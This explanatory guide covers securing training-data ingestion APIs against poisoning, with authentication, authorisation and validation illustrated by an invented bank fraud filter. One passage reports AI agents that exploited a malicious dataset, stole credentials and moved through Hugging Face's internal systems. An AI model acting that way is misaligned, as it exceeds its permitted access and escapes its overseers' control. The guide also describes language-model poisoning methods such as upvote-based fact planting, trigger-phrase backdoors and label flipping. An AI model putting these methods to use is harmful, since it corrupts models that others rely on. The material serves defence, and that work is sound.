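# Securing training-data ingestion APIs against poisoning: authentication, authorisation and input validation

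## What is a data-ingestion API, and how can it be used to poison a model?

A data-ingestion API, or ingestion API, is an interface through which people or programs submit records that may be used to train or fine-tune a machine-learning model. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of example records. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller set to teach a general model a particular task. Because the model learns from the records, anyone who can write to the API has some influence over the model. An attacker can abuse this influence through data poisoning, which means deliberately adding or altering training records to change how the trained model behaves.

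Ordinary web security offers several controls for a data-ingestion API. Authentication establishes which person or program is sending a request, authorisation determines what that sender may do, and input validation checks whether the submitted record has the expected form and content. Engineers developed these controls mainly to protect accounts and databases. They only partly protect against poisoning, because a poisoned record can arrive as a well-formed request from a customer in good standing.

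### Forms of ingestion API

Chandramouli and Butcher (2025) define an application programming interface (API) as a collection of commands or endpoints through which two pieces of software communicate. An endpoint is an address that accepts one kind of request. Their report, *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts even a plain table of comma-separated values sent over the old File Transfer Protocol as an API. A supplier's nightly file drop is therefore an ingestion API even if nobody in the company calls it one. Chandramouli and Butcher also observe that most organisations have gaps in their API inventories, and that interfaces teams build for testing or quick fixes often bypass security review.

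Training data commonly arrives in one of six ways. In a bulk upload, a sender transfers a file of many records. An event stream carries records one at a time as things happen, for example each card payment. A labelling tool shows a worker an item and sends back the worker's label. A feedback button sends a user's vote or complaint about something on the screen. A partner feed brings records from another organisation's systems, usually on a schedule. A fine-tuning file upload lets a model provider's customer submit examples and receive a customised model.

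These forms differ in how much of each record the sender writes. A customer who uploads a fine-tuning file writes all of it, a labelling contractor may control one field, and a user with a feedback button may control only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can plant false facts even through the button. The attacker chooses the prompt and the vote, but the model writes the response. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and give a true statement on heads or a false one on tails, then upvotes the false statement whenever it comes up. Preference tuning, a kind of training that makes well-rated responses more likely, then strengthens the falsehood, and the model repeats it in answer to ordinary questions. Hillel and colleagues report that hundreds of such interactions were enough to implant invented facts, fake financial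 news and insecure coding habits in a small open model.

Hillel and colleagues also measured an upper limit by placing poisoned records directly in the training data, where they made up 10 per cent of 2,000 records. The model then chose the planted falsehood in 97 per cent of multiple-choice trials, while its score on a short general-knowledge test fell only from 63.2 to 62.9 per cent. This experiment gave the attacker more access than a button does. A tenth of the data is also a large share, although they cite evidence that the absolute number of poisoned records matters more than the proportion. Exposure to poisoning is common. According to *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025), human-feedback datasets typically come from people using a model "in the wild", so someone could tilt the result towards a political group or an unscientific view.

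### An invented example: the bank's fraud filter

A hypothetical bank fine-tunes a language model each month to classify messages as fraudulent or legitimate. Each run uses 100,000 records from three sources.

| Source | Senders | Records | Average per sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' reports | 20,000 accounts | 60,000 | 3 |
| Contractors' labels | 50 contractors | 30,000 | 600 |
| Partner feed | 1 service account | 10,000 | 10,000 |

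Customers forward suspicious messages and mark them as fraudulent, or mark a message as legitimate when the filter has caught it by mistake. The contractors choose labels for messages that the bank has picked. The partner, say a telephone company, sends labelled messages through a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person.

The last column matters for security because it shows how much of the month's training data someone could control with one credential. A typical customer account supplies 3 records in every 100,000, a contractor's login supplies 600, and the partner's single credential supplies a tenth of the total.

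### The path of one record

Suppose a customer receives a text message claiming that she owes a small delivery fee for a waiting parcel. She taps "Report fraud" in her bank's app. The app sends a request over an encrypted connection, containing the text of the message, the label "fraudulent", and a credential, which is data the bank can check to confirm whose account is being used.

The request first reaches an API gateway, a server that sits in front of many APIs. As Chandramouli and Butcher describe it, the gateway matches each request to the right endpoint, applies that endpoint's policy and passes the request to the software that processes it. The policy might include a rate limit, which caps how many requests a sender may make in a given time.

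The identity check comes next. Chandramouli and Butcher recommend authenticating both the software that makes the call and the user it acts for, here the bank's app and the customer. An automated job that runs at night has no human user, so they advise giving it a service account so that the same rules can apply. For the permission check, the app must have the right to submit reports at all, and the customer must have the right to create this particular record. She may be allowed to add her own report but not to edit anyone else's.

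The API then validates the record. At its simplest, this means checking that the required fields are present and of the right type, and that there are no extra fields. Chandramouli and Butcher add a second test, because well-formed input can still be malicious. Their example is a "name" field that obeys its 100-character limit but contains a command aimed at the database behind the API. A poisoned training record is a harder problem because it may contain nothing that would harm the server, and the damage appears only weeks later, in the behaviour of a model trained on it.

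A record that passes goes into a quarantine store, which no training job can read until a reviewer or an automated check approves the contents. This design follows a broader recommendation in *Development-time threats*, guidance from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), to keep training data in separate areas with restricted access. OWASP treats data from external suppliers, data from live operation and the training environment itself as distinct areas.

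At the end of the month the bank copies the approved records into a training snapshot, the fixed, versioned set that one training run uses. It fine-tunes the model on the snapshot, tests the result and releases it. The customer's report now has a small effect on how the filter treats the next message about a parcel.

### The goals of poisoning

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (current edition March 2025), a taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems, provides the standard vocabulary. It defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples, and it distinguishes attacks by the adversary's goal.

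An attacker may simply want the model to fail. NIST calls this availability poisoning, which makes the model worse on inputs of every kind until nobody can rely on it. At the bank, enough wrong labels would make the filter block genuine payment confirmations, and the staff might switch it off. Such attacks are usually detectable because accuracy and other standard performance measures fall sharply.

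Targeted poisoning changes the model's output on a small number of chosen inputs. For example, a fraudster might want the filter to pass messages that imitate one particular charity. Overall accuracy can stay almost the same, so the bank's usual tests may show no change. NIST considers these attacks notoriously hard to defend against.

A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. NIST credits the first such attack to Gu and colleagues, who in 2017 added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The resulting classifier assigned any image with the patch to the attacker's chosen category. In the bank's case, an attacker could submit a batch of messages that contain an odd phrase, such as "ref. blue heron", and are labelled "legitimate". The model would then classify any scam containing that phrase as legitimate.

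To use a backdoor, an attacker must influence both the training data and the inputs that the finished model receives. Fraudsters can easily meet the second requirement with a fraud filter, since they write the messages it checks. Backdoors are hard to detect because, as OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* explains, the model may behave normally until the trigger appears. Someone who doesn't know the trigger phrase has little reason to test for it.

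In its guidance on development-time threats, OWASP treats "targeted data poisoning" and "backdoor" as names for the same thing and calls poisoning that affects regular inputs "sabotage". NIST separates targeted poisoning from backdoors, which is more useful for the bank because a targeted attack can work on messages the fraudster never touches, while a backdoor needs the trigger in each message.

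### The means of poisoning

The most direct method is to submit new records. For example, a fraudster can open an account at the bank, send scam messages to his own phone and report them through the app as legitimate. Each request is valid, and the API processes it as designed.

Someone who controls labels can change a record's label without altering its text, which is called label flipping. For example, a contractor could read a scam message and mark it "legitimate". NIST notes that degrading a whole model this way may require poisoning a large percentage of the records. A targeted attack needs far fewer, because the model learns the wrong label from several examples the attacker inserts.

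An attacker can also alter existing records if the API lets senders correct earlier submissions and its permissions are too loose. OWASP lists the database, the route to it, and the supplier before delivery as other places where someone can alter data. A limit on new submissions doesn't prevent these changes because they don't add records.

Poisoned records can also have correct labels, which is known as clean-label poisoning. NIST regards this as a realistic threat wherever outsiders supply the examples and someone else labels them. In malware detection, for example, anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence service, and antivirus software then labels it. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned records than backdoors where the attacker also controls the labels.

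Correctly labelled data can still poison a model. NIST describes an early attack on spam filters in which Nelson and colleagues designed spam emails containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. The emails were correctly labelled as spam, but a filter trained on them came to associate ordinary words with spam and blocked more genuine messages. A fraudster could try the same on the bank by sending customers scams full of phrases from the bank's own notices. Customers would honestly report the scams as fraud, and the model might learn to treat the real notices as suspicious. Checking the labels would not reveal the attack, because they would all be correct.

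NIST says that poisoning is difficult to mount in the real world because it requires control over the training process, and it documents only a few incidents. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew it in less than 24 hours, after users poisoned it through conversation. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. On VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, someone submitted many near-identical samples of one ransomware family so that the system would misclassify it. NIST's point applies less to a system with an ingestion API, because the API gives senders some of that control by design. All three systems also kept updating on new data. The bank's system does too, but its monthly snapshot leaves time to check the records before each update.

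### Four attackers

What an attacker can do depends heavily on their initial access. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025), a method for assessing risks to machine-learning systems, uses a questionnaire that covers one threat actor at a time, such as an employee, a customer or an external attacker, because their capabilities, knowledge and aims differ. For an ingestion API, it is useful to distinguish attacks by the credential used and the origin of the poisoned record.

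An outsider has no valid credential for the API, so to submit anything they must find an endpoint that doesn't check credentials or get past the check.

A credential thief uses a real sender's stolen or leaked credential, so the bank's system treats the thief's data as coming from that sender. The choice of victim affects how much data the thief can send without it looking unusual, because the partner's key opens a channel that normally carries 10,000 records, while a customer's password opens one that normally carries three.

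A hostile contributor uses its own valid credential to submit poisoned records on purpose. Examples include the fraudster with a real bank account, a contractor who takes a bribe, and the attacker in *LLM Hypnosis*, who needs only a regular user's access. One attacker can also open many accounts. OWASP describes someone who creates fake accounts to post favourable reviews, so that a shop's system recommends certain products more often. Security researchers use the term Sybil attack when one attacker poses as many senders to get around per-sender limits.

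A deceived contributor is an honest sender who passes on records that someone else has poisoned. The attacker may never contact the API. For example, the bank's partner might collect scam reports from a public website where fraudsters also submit reports, or copy text from a page that an attacker has edited. The customers who reported scams stuffed with the bank's phrases were also deceived contributors, even though they labelled every message correctly.

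An employee who misuses a valid API credential counts as a hostile contributor here. If an employee edits the training database directly, they bypass the API, and only controls on the database itself can stop them.

### Authentic, unaltered and true

People who call data "verified" may mean that it came from the named sender, that nobody has altered it since, or that it is true. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) has separate terms for these. "Data origin authentication" confirms that the source of the data is as claimed. "Data integrity" means that the data has not undergone unauthorised or accidental change, destruction or loss. The glossary explicitly excludes from data integrity the correctness of the information and the trustworthiness of its source, which it calls "correctness integrity" and "source integrity".

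Origin and integrity depend on each other, since nobody can confirm the source of a record that has changed in transit. A digital signature can verify both. The partner computes the signature from its records and a private key that only it should hold, and the bank checks it with the corresponding public key. If someone changes a label in transit, the signature no longer matches and the bank can reject the delivery. As Shirey points out, such a service detects changes but cannot prevent them.

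The signature check establishes that whoever signed the records had the partner's key, so a thief with a copy of that key can also produce valid signatures. The check detects only changes made after signing. If one of the partner's employees changes a label beforehand, the signature will still be valid. With authentication, write permissions and signatures, the bank can therefore learn a good deal about where a record came from and whether anyone has tampered with it since it was signed, but not whether a message labelled "legitimate" really is legitimate.

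A model can be poisoned even if every record is true. For example, a scammer can fill a message with a bank's own phrases. A customer who receives it may report it under her own account and correctly label it a scam. Even if nobody alters her report afterwards, it can still teach the model to block the bank's genuine notices.

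## How can the API establish who is sending data?

An ingestion API authenticates a sender by checking evidence that only that sender could supply, such as a secret string or a calculation made with a private key. Some methods require the sender to transmit the secret in every request, while others let the sender prove that it holds the secret without revealing it, which leaves an attacker much less to copy.

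A request that identifies both the calling software and its user often carries two credentials. Chandramouli and Butcher give the common example of an API key for the software and a token for the user.

### Static API keys

A static API key is a long random string that the bank issues once. The partner's program attaches the key to every request, and the bank looks it up to find out whose it is. Anyone with a copy of the key can send requests in the partner's name.

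According to Android Developers' *Insecure API usage*, an attacker can extract a static API key from a mobile app or intercept it when the app contacts the API. If the bank built one key into its customer app, all 20,000 customers would have a copy on their phones. Google Cloud's *Why and when to use API keys* explains that a key identifies the calling project, not the person using it, and that a stolen key works until its owner revokes or regenerates it.

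Encryption in transit stops most interception, and Chandramouli and Butcher call for it even on APIs that carry only public data. They also advise sending tokens in request headers rather than in web addresses, which servers and browsers routinely log. Neither measure helps if a developer pastes a key into a public notebook.

### Signed requests

A sender can avoid transmitting its secret by using it to sign each request. In a common scheme the bank and the partner share a secret, and the partner's program computes a keyed hash, a short code that depends on both the secret and the message:

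signature = HMAC(secret, endpoint + timestamp + nonce + record)

HMAC is a standard formula for keyed hashes. The timestamp records when the data was sent, and the nonce is a random value that the sender uses only once. The bank repeats the calculation with its own copy of the secret and compares the results. Nobody can work backwards from the signature to the secret.

Suppose the partner submits a scam message about a parcel at 09:00:00, with the label "fraudulent" and the nonce 7f3a91 (a real nonce would be longer). The bank accepts timestamps within five minutes of its own clock and stores each sender's nonces for ten minutes. It needs all ten minutes because a request stamped five minutes ahead of the bank's clock stays acceptable for that long.

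| What reaches the bank | Timestamp | Nonce | Signature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original, at 09:00:01 | Recent | New | Matches | Accepted |
| An exact copy, at 09:00:30 | Recent | Already used | Matches | Rejected |
| An exact copy, at 10:00:00 | Too old | No longer remembered | Matches | Rejected |
| A copy with a fresh timestamp and nonce | Recent | New | Does not match | Rejected |
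| The original, intercepted and relabelled "legitimate" | Recent | New | Does not match | Rejected |
| A new false record, signed with the stolen secret | Recent | New | Matches | Accepted |

A replay attack resends an exact copy of an earlier request and can poison a model without anyone writing a false record. An attacker who found one genuine report in a server log and sent it a thousand times could give that message far more influence on the filter than it should have, unless the bank removed duplicates before training.

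The bank has to check whether a nonce has been used and record it in a single step, or two copies that arrive together could both pass. It also needs a permanent identifier on each record to recognise legitimate repeats. If the partner's connection fails before the bank replies, the partner's program will resend the record with a new nonce, and the signature check will accept it.

A thief who captures a signed request still needs the signing secret to forge another. The partner and the bank both hold this secret, so a thief could steal it from either. The partner can remove this weakness by signing with a private key, because the bank then stores only the public key, which cannot create signatures.

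### Short-lived tokens

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard for giving software temporary access to an API. The partner's program first proves its identity to an authorisation server, for example with a client secret. The server returns an access token that might last 15 minutes, and the program attaches it to each submission. When the token expires, the program requests another. When a customer logs in, the app receives a token for her account. The token can also list what its holder may do.

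Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which are signed and contain the holder's identity and an expiry time. The API can check a JWT without contacting the authorisation server. Chandramouli and Butcher advise verifying the signature and expiry time on every request. An API with many clients may need to look up a different key for each one. In that case, Synopsys recommends confirming that the identity in the JWT matches the client whose key the API retrieved. Without this check, one partner could sign a token in another partner's name.

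Ordinary OAuth access tokens are bearer tokens, so whoever holds one can use it. Their short lifetime limits the damage if a thief copies one from a log. It does little against a thief who takes the client secret or a refresh token, because that thief can keep requesting new access tokens.

### Tokens and connections tied to a private key

An authorisation server can bind a token to a key by including a fingerprint of the sender's public key or certificate in the token. The sender must then prove with each request or connection that it holds the matching private key. One method, called DPoP (demonstrating proof of possession), has the sender sign a short statement containing the request's address, the time and a unique identifier. Someone who copies only the token cannot sign that statement. The signature does not cover the submitted record, so the connection's encryption must still protect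 the record from changes in transit.

With mutual TLS, the partner proves its identity when the connection opens. TLS is the encryption that protects ordinary web traffic, and normally only the server presents a certificate, a signed document that links a name to a public key. In mutual TLS, the partner's program also presents a certificate and signs part of the opening exchange with its private key. The bank checks this signature and confirms that a trusted issuer issued the certificate. Each connection requires a new signature, so an attacker can't use a recording of an old one to connect.

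A thief must therefore obtain the private key, take over the machine that uses it, or persuade the issuer to grant a certificate in the partner's name. Special hardware can store the key and prevent it from being exported, so a thief has to keep control of the machine for as long as the attack lasts.

Chandramouli and Butcher describe an external gateway that ends the encrypted connection and forwards the request, after which the servers behind it cannot identify the software that made the call. The gateway can pass on the client's certificate in a header, but those servers must accept that header only from the gateway, because an attacker could otherwise forge it.

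### Workload identity for programs

When a program runs unattended, nobody is there to enter a password, so developers often save a credential in its configuration file, where it can leak. Workload identity removes the need for a saved credential. The platform that runs the program checks the program's identity, for example by confirming which approved software package it started from, and issues it a short-lived certificate or token. SPIFFE, an open standard for workload identity, specifies both certificates and JSON Web Tokens (JWTs).

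The partner's files contain no long-lasting secret to steal, which leaves the running program and the system that issues the identities as targets. Chandramouli and Butcher warn that when a system exchanges credentials on behalf of many callers, one caller may trick it into using another's credential. They suggest giving each application its own gateway so that no component holds credentials for more than one application.

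The methods compare as follows for a credential thief.

| Method | What the thief must steal | How long the theft remains useful |
|---|---|---|
| Static API key | Any copy of the key | Until someone revokes the key |
| Signed request | The signing secret or private key | Until someone revokes it |
| Short-lived bearer token | The token | Until the token expires |
| Token bound to a key | The token and the private key | Until the token expires |
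| Mutual TLS | The private key | Until the certificate expires or someone revokes it |
| Workload identity | Control of the program or the issuing system | While control lasts, and until any copied credential expires |

Both token entries assume that the thief cannot obtain new tokens.

### Human labellers

A contractor who labels messages for the bank logs in through a browser. Passwords can be guessed, and many people use the same one for several sites. Chandramouli and Butcher recommend limiting login attempts, checking passwords against known leaks and requiring multi-factor authentication, which combines different types of evidence such as a password and a physical device.

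Some second factors are easy to phish. If a contractor enters a six-digit code on a fake login page, the attacker can type it into the real page within seconds. A security key or passkey prevents this by creating a separate key pair for each website. The real site sends a random challenge, and the contractor's device signs both the challenge and the address of the site the browser is visiting. A fake site has a different address, so it cannot obtain a signature that the real site would accept.

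NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Revision 4, July 2025) set standards for users of US government systems, including contractors, and other organisations can use them as a yardstick. The lowest of their three authentication levels requires one factor. The middle level requires two and obliges the service to offer a phishing-resistant option. A labelling service could meet that requirement while its contractors went on using codes, so the bank would have to make the phishing-resistant login compulsory. Even then, malware on a contractor's computer could steal the session token that the browser usually receives after login.

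Logging in also differs from identity proofing, which establishes the real person behind an account, and NIST has separate assurance levels for the two. If a contractor registers under a false name and logs in with a security key, the bank can be confident that the same key is used each time, but it doesn't know who the contractor is. If another contractor shows a passport when joining but protects the account with a weak password, the bank knows whose account it is but has little assurance about who is using it today. The bank needs both checks to hold a particular person responsible for a set of labels, though a contractor could still hand the security key to a friend.

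### Faulty checks

An outsider may not need to steal credentials if the API checks them badly. OWASP lists broken authentication second among its ten main API risks. *API 02:2023 — Broken authentication*, a summary of that entry, includes APIs that fail to validate tokens or that accept JWTs with weak signatures or none. A JWT names the algorithm used to sign it, and "none" is a permitted value. An attacker could write a token with the partner's name, set the algorithm to "none" and omit the signature, and a badly configured API would accept it.

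The summary also advises developers to check every way to authenticate, including password resets and one-time links. A security key gives a contractor little protection if an attacker can reset the account by email. According to Cloudflare's *What is the OWASP API Security Top 10?*, the 2023 list is the latest for APIs. The OWASP Top 10:2025 is a separate list for applications in general.

Chandramouli and Butcher recommend authentication first, then authorisation, then validation against the API's own rules, because validation error messages can reveal information. If the bank validated records first, someone without a credential could use the error messages to learn which poisoned records would pass.

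### Rotation and revocation

Rotation replaces a credential with a new one, and revocation makes a credential stop working. To rotate the partner's key without losing deliveries, the bank issues a second key, waits until the partner's program has switched to it, and then revokes the first. Regular rotation limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential if nobody notices the theft.

The partner sends the bank 10,000 records a month, or about 333 a day. A thief who used the partner's static key for three days at that rate could submit 1,000 records, around 1 per cent of the bank's training snapshot. A thief with a 15-minute bearer token could submit three or four at the same rate, though a faster attack would submit more.

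Revoking a JWT early is difficult because the API normally accepts any JWT with a valid signature and a future expiry time. The API can keep a list of revoked tokens, but it must then check the list on every request. Chandramouli and Butcher recommend being able to block an individual user's credential during an incident, for example at the gateway. They also call for periodically rotating the keys that sign tokens, since anyone who stole one could create a token for any sender.

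Revoking the stolen credential does not affect records the thief has already submitted. If the bank stores the credential's identifier with each record, its staff can find those records and hold them back from the next snapshot.

### Leaked credentials that could write to training data

Researchers have repeatedly found working credentials for training datasets in public places. *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* (Lanyado, 2023) describes how the security company Lasso Security searched for leaked tokens to Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing models and datasets. In November 2023, its researchers searched code on GitHub and Hugging Face for strings in the token format. GitHub showed only the first 100 of about 2,400 results, so they repeated the search with every possible pair of opening characters to reach the rest. They sent each token to Hugging Face's "whoami" function,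 which reported whether it was valid, who owned it and what it allowed.

The researchers found 1,681 valid tokens that gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations. Of these, 655 had write permission, including 77 that could write to organisations' accounts. The researchers had write access to 14 datasets with tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month. To show that a leaked token could write to a major organisation's account, they created a model repository called "test" in the account for Meta's Llama models. Lanyado didn't report any change to a dataset or any model trained on poisoned data.

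The study also found that Hugging Face had not fully revoked an older type of organisation token. Hugging Face had announced that it was retiring these tokens, and its software library refused to log in with them. The researchers changed the library's login function and could still use the tokens to download private models, although not to write. Hugging Face fixed the problem after they reported it. An attacker can easily remove a check that runs on their own computer, so the server must reject retired tokens.

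After a later exposure of secrets on Spaces, its application-hosting service, Hugging Face removed all organisation tokens from the service. In a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, the company said this improved traceability and that it had expanded its system for finding and cancelling leaked tokens.

Leaks continued, as Ayrey reported in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, which describes a much larger search by Truffle Security in 2026. The company copied the public datasets on Hugging Face, about 187 million unique files, and tested the credentials it found with the services that had issued them. It found 787 live Hugging Face tokens, of which 237 had write access and 70 had administrator rights over an organisation. Some belonged to people with a direct role in producing training data. A data-labelling vendor had published a corporate upload token in one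 of its datasets, and an administrator of several pretraining-data organisations had exposed a write token in the same way.

Lasso searched code repositories while Truffle searched the contents of datasets, so the lower count doesn't show that exposure fell after 2023. Both companies sell security products, but their counts are based on tests of live credentials. Ayrey says Truffle used the credentials only to verify them and check metadata, so the scan shows what the tokens allowed, but not whether anyone had used them for poisoning.

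It also shows why deleting a leaked secret is not enough. About 700 of the Hugging Face tokens had reached the datasets through automated collection of public text and code. Across all types of credential, 44 per cent appeared in more than one dataset, and one key appeared in 1,131. Hugging Face scans public uploads and emails the author when it finds a live secret, but many owners don't act. It automatically revokes its own tokens when an organisation on its Enterprise plan publishes them, but this doesn't cover other accounts or tokens copied from elsewhere. Ayrey concludes that only rotation works, because it makes every copy useless at once.

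According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset exploited two flaws in the company's data-processing software in July 2026 and ran code on one of its machines. From there the attackers, a group of AI agents, stole cloud credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. In its August 2026 technical report on the incident, OpenAI says the agents were probably its own.

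Hugging Face confirmed unauthorised access to some internal datasets and to credentials used by its services. It revoked and replaced the affected credentials and advised users to rotate theirs. It found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, but it published that finding within days of the attack, while still assessing the effect on partners and customers. In this attack, a submitted dataset led to stolen credentials. Workload identity alone would not have prevented this, because an attacker who runs code inside a trusted program can use that program's identity.

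### Authentication against the four attackers

Every method described here stops an outsider if the API applies it correctly at every endpoint. Weak points include forgotten test interfaces, default passwords and software that receives a token but never checks it. Authentication also gives little protection if the bank lets anybody register, because an outsider can then sign up as a contributor.

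The choice of method matters most against a credential thief. A static key is the easiest to steal and use. Signatures with nonces stop someone who has only captured old requests, short-lived tokens limit how long a thief can use them, and a private key locked in hardware forces the thief to work through the real sender's machine. Once the thief controls that machine, none of these methods can distinguish the thief's requests from the sender's.

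A hostile contributor passes every authentication check with its own credential, but authentication still helps the bank link poisoned records to an account, close the account and, if the bank has verified the owner's identity, take legal action. A contractor may claim that somebody stole the credential. This is plausible for a password or a static key, but less so if the labels came through a session that began with a security key the contractor still has.

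A contributor who has been deceived into sending false data also passes authentication, and tracing the account then identifies an honest sender. Even if the telephone company used mutual TLS with a hardware-protected key, its deliveries would still include any false reports it had collected from the public.

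## What should an authenticated sender be allowed to write?

Once the bank has authenticated a request, it has to decide what the sender's credential permits. The usual principle is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the permissions its task requires. A customer who reports scam messages needs to create a few records and fill in a few fields. If customers' credentials allow more than that, a thief who steals one or a fraudster who opens an account can do more too.

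A write permission for training data should specify the dataset, the operation, the records and the fields.

### Datasets and operations

The partner's service account should be able to write only to the quarantine area for the partner's own feed. It has no reason to write to the contractors' labels, and even less reason to write to the test set, the labelled messages the bank uses to evaluate each new model. Someone who can write to the test set can hide an attack on the training data. Suppose a fraudster has planted the trigger phrase "ref. blue heron" in the training data, and also adds scams containing that phrase to the test set, labelled "legitimate". The poisoned model will score better on those messages than a clean model would.

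The main write operations within a dataset are append, overwrite and delete. Most senders need only append, which adds a record and leaves existing ones alone. If the partner's key also allowed overwriting, anyone who stole it could relabel all 10,000 of the month's partner records. Deletion can poison a model too. If a fraudster deletes every report about parcel-fee scams, the filter loses the examples it needs to catch them, even though all the remaining records are genuine.

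Honest senders make mistakes, so an append-only API needs a way to correct them. The bank can accept a correction as a new record that refers to the old one, and keep both. The correction goes through quarantine like any other submission, and the next training snapshot uses the latest approved version.

OAuth tokens express permissions as scopes, short names such as "reports:create" or "labels:create". The authorisation server lists the scopes in the token, and each endpoint should reject any token that lacks the scope it requires. Narrow scopes limit the harm a leaked token can do. Most of the working Hugging Face tokens that Lasso Security found in 2023 had no write permission, so a thief could have used them to read private data but not change it.

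An API can define its permissions well and still fail to enforce them. OWASP's 2023 list of API risks calls this "broken function level authorization". According to a summary of the entry, *API 05:2023 — Broken function level authorization*, some APIs rely on the sender's own software to call only the operations meant for that user. An attacker can work out the hidden administrative operations and call them directly, sometimes by changing only the web address or the HTTP verb, which names the requested action. *Reviewing the 2023 OWASP API Top 10*, from ISACA, a professional association for IT audit and security, gives the example of replacing GET, which reads a record, with PUT, which overwrites it.

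The bank's customer app has no button for approving records, but that does not protect an approval endpoint on the same server. The summary of the OWASP entry recommends denying all access by default and allowing each group only the operations it needs.

### Records

A scope such as "reports:correct" permits a kind of action without limiting whose reports the customer may correct. Suppose a customer's app sends a correction for report 48213. She changes the number to 48214, and the API relabels another customer's scam report as "legitimate". This happens because the server accepts the identifier in the request without checking whether she may correct that report. OWASP calls this flaw "broken object level authorization" and puts it first on its list of API security risks. ISACA describes it as the most common and damaging API vulnerability. *API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization*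 points out that sequential identifiers make the problem worse, because an attacker can work through all of them.

To prevent this, the API must look up the record's owner on every request and check that it matches the identity in the token. Long random identifiers make guessing harder but cannot replace this check, because identifiers leak through logs and shared links. ISACA recommends automated tests for this flaw. The bank's test could log in as one customer, try to correct another customer's report, and block the software release if the attempt succeeds.

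Contractors need a different rule because they don't own the messages they label. The bank can let each contractor label only the messages it has assigned to him. Suppose 300 of the 30,000 messages to be labelled in a month imitate one charity. A contractor who receives 600 messages at random will see about six of them. If he could choose which messages to label, he could find all 300 and mark every one "legitimate".

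### Fields

A third OWASP entry, "broken object property level authorization", concerns individual fields. *API 03:2023* describes an API that stores whatever it receives as an object without filtering it, which security engineers call mass assignment. The sender can add a field that does not appear in the app, and the server saves it with the rest. In ISACA's example, a user upgrades a basic subscription by adding "account-type=business" to a request.

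OWASP's *Mass Assignment Cheat Sheet* cites a 2012 attack on the code-hosting site GitHub. An unguarded field let a user attach his own public key to any organisation's account, after which he could change the code in its repositories.

Several fields in a training record are equally sensitive, most obviously the label. The simplest design copies the customer's choice into the training label. A safer design stores that choice in a separate field as the customer's opinion, and the bank sets the training label after a contractor has looked at the message or several independent reports agree. A fraudster who wants to plant a backdoor needs a message that contains the trigger and carries the wrong label. He can do this alone if one credential controls both the text and the label, but if contractors supply the labels, he needs one to help him or has to deceive one. He can still attempt a clean-label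 attack.

This protection does not cover the partner's feed, because the partner sends both text and labels. The bank would extend it to that feed by treating the partner's labels as opinions too and having contractors check some of them.

Some training software gives each record a sample weight, which determines how much it counts. In outline, the software tries to minimise

total error = w₁ × error₁ + w₂ × error₂ + ... + wₙ × errorₙ

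where w₁ is the weight of the first record and error₁ is the model's error on it. If every weight is 1, a customer with three records has 3/100,000 of the total weight, or 0.003 per cent. If she can set her own weights and chooses 1,000, her three records have 3,000/102,997, or about 2.9 per cent. She has gained nearly a thousandfold without sending an extra record.

The API should set the source name from the authenticated credential. A sender who can set it themselves can submit records as a trusted partner, avoid limits on their own account and mislead anyone who later investigates. Senders who collect data elsewhere may still need to report where they found it, and the API should store that in a separate field for the claimed origin.

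The sender must also not control the train/test split, which assigns each record to training or to the test set, for the same reason that the sender must not have direct access to the test set. If the bank assigns records automatically by an ordinary hash of their text, a fraudster can compute the same hash and add spaces to a message until it lands in the set he wants. A keyed hash with a secret known only to the bank prevents this.

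OWASP mainly recommends listing the fields a sender may set (an allowlist), or reading requests into a separate object that contains only those fields. It also mentions listing sensitive fields to block (a blocklist). MITRE, the non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, prefers allowlists where possible. If a developer later adds sample weights and forgets to update the list, senders can set them under a blocklist but not under an allowlist.

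Reading fields can be risky as well. In 2023, OWASP merged mass assignment with excessive data exposure because both come from failing to check permissions on individual properties, according to release notes quoted in Akamai's *OWASP Top 10 API Security Risks*. Suppose the bank's API returns the whole stored record after each submission, including a score for how suspicious the message looks, which the app hides. A fraudster who calls the API directly can read the score and reword his message until it falls.

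### Permissions for the bank

The bank could assign the following permissions.

| Identity | May write | May read | Must not be able to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | New reports and corrections to her own: message text and her opinion | Her own reports | Set the training label, weight, source or split |
| Contractor | One label for each assigned message | Assigned messages | Change the text or choose which messages to label |
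| Partner | New records in its own feed: text and suggested labels | Delivery receipts | Overwrite or delete earlier deliveries |
| Validation service | Check results attached to quarantined records | The quarantine store | Edit or approve records |
| Approver | A decision to approve or reject | Quarantined records and check results | Submit or edit records |
| Training job | The new model and its logs | Approved snapshots | Read the quarantine store or write training data |

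Another program, the snapshot builder, copies approved records into the training snapshot and fills in the weights and the split. Only the builder can write to the snapshot store, and it can create snapshots but not change them afterwards.

With permissions this narrow, staff have to maintain more accounts, and urgent repairs take longer because nobody can edit the data directly. Teams often respond by creating an administrator account that can do everything, and its credential becomes the most valuable one to steal.

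### Separation of duties

The table also applies separation of duties, the principle that no single identity should control every step of a sensitive process. Banks use it for payments, where one employee enters a large transfer and another releases it. For training data, the identity that submits a record cannot approve it. The API enforces this by comparing the submitter's identifier with the approver's and by refusing the approver role to any account that can submit.

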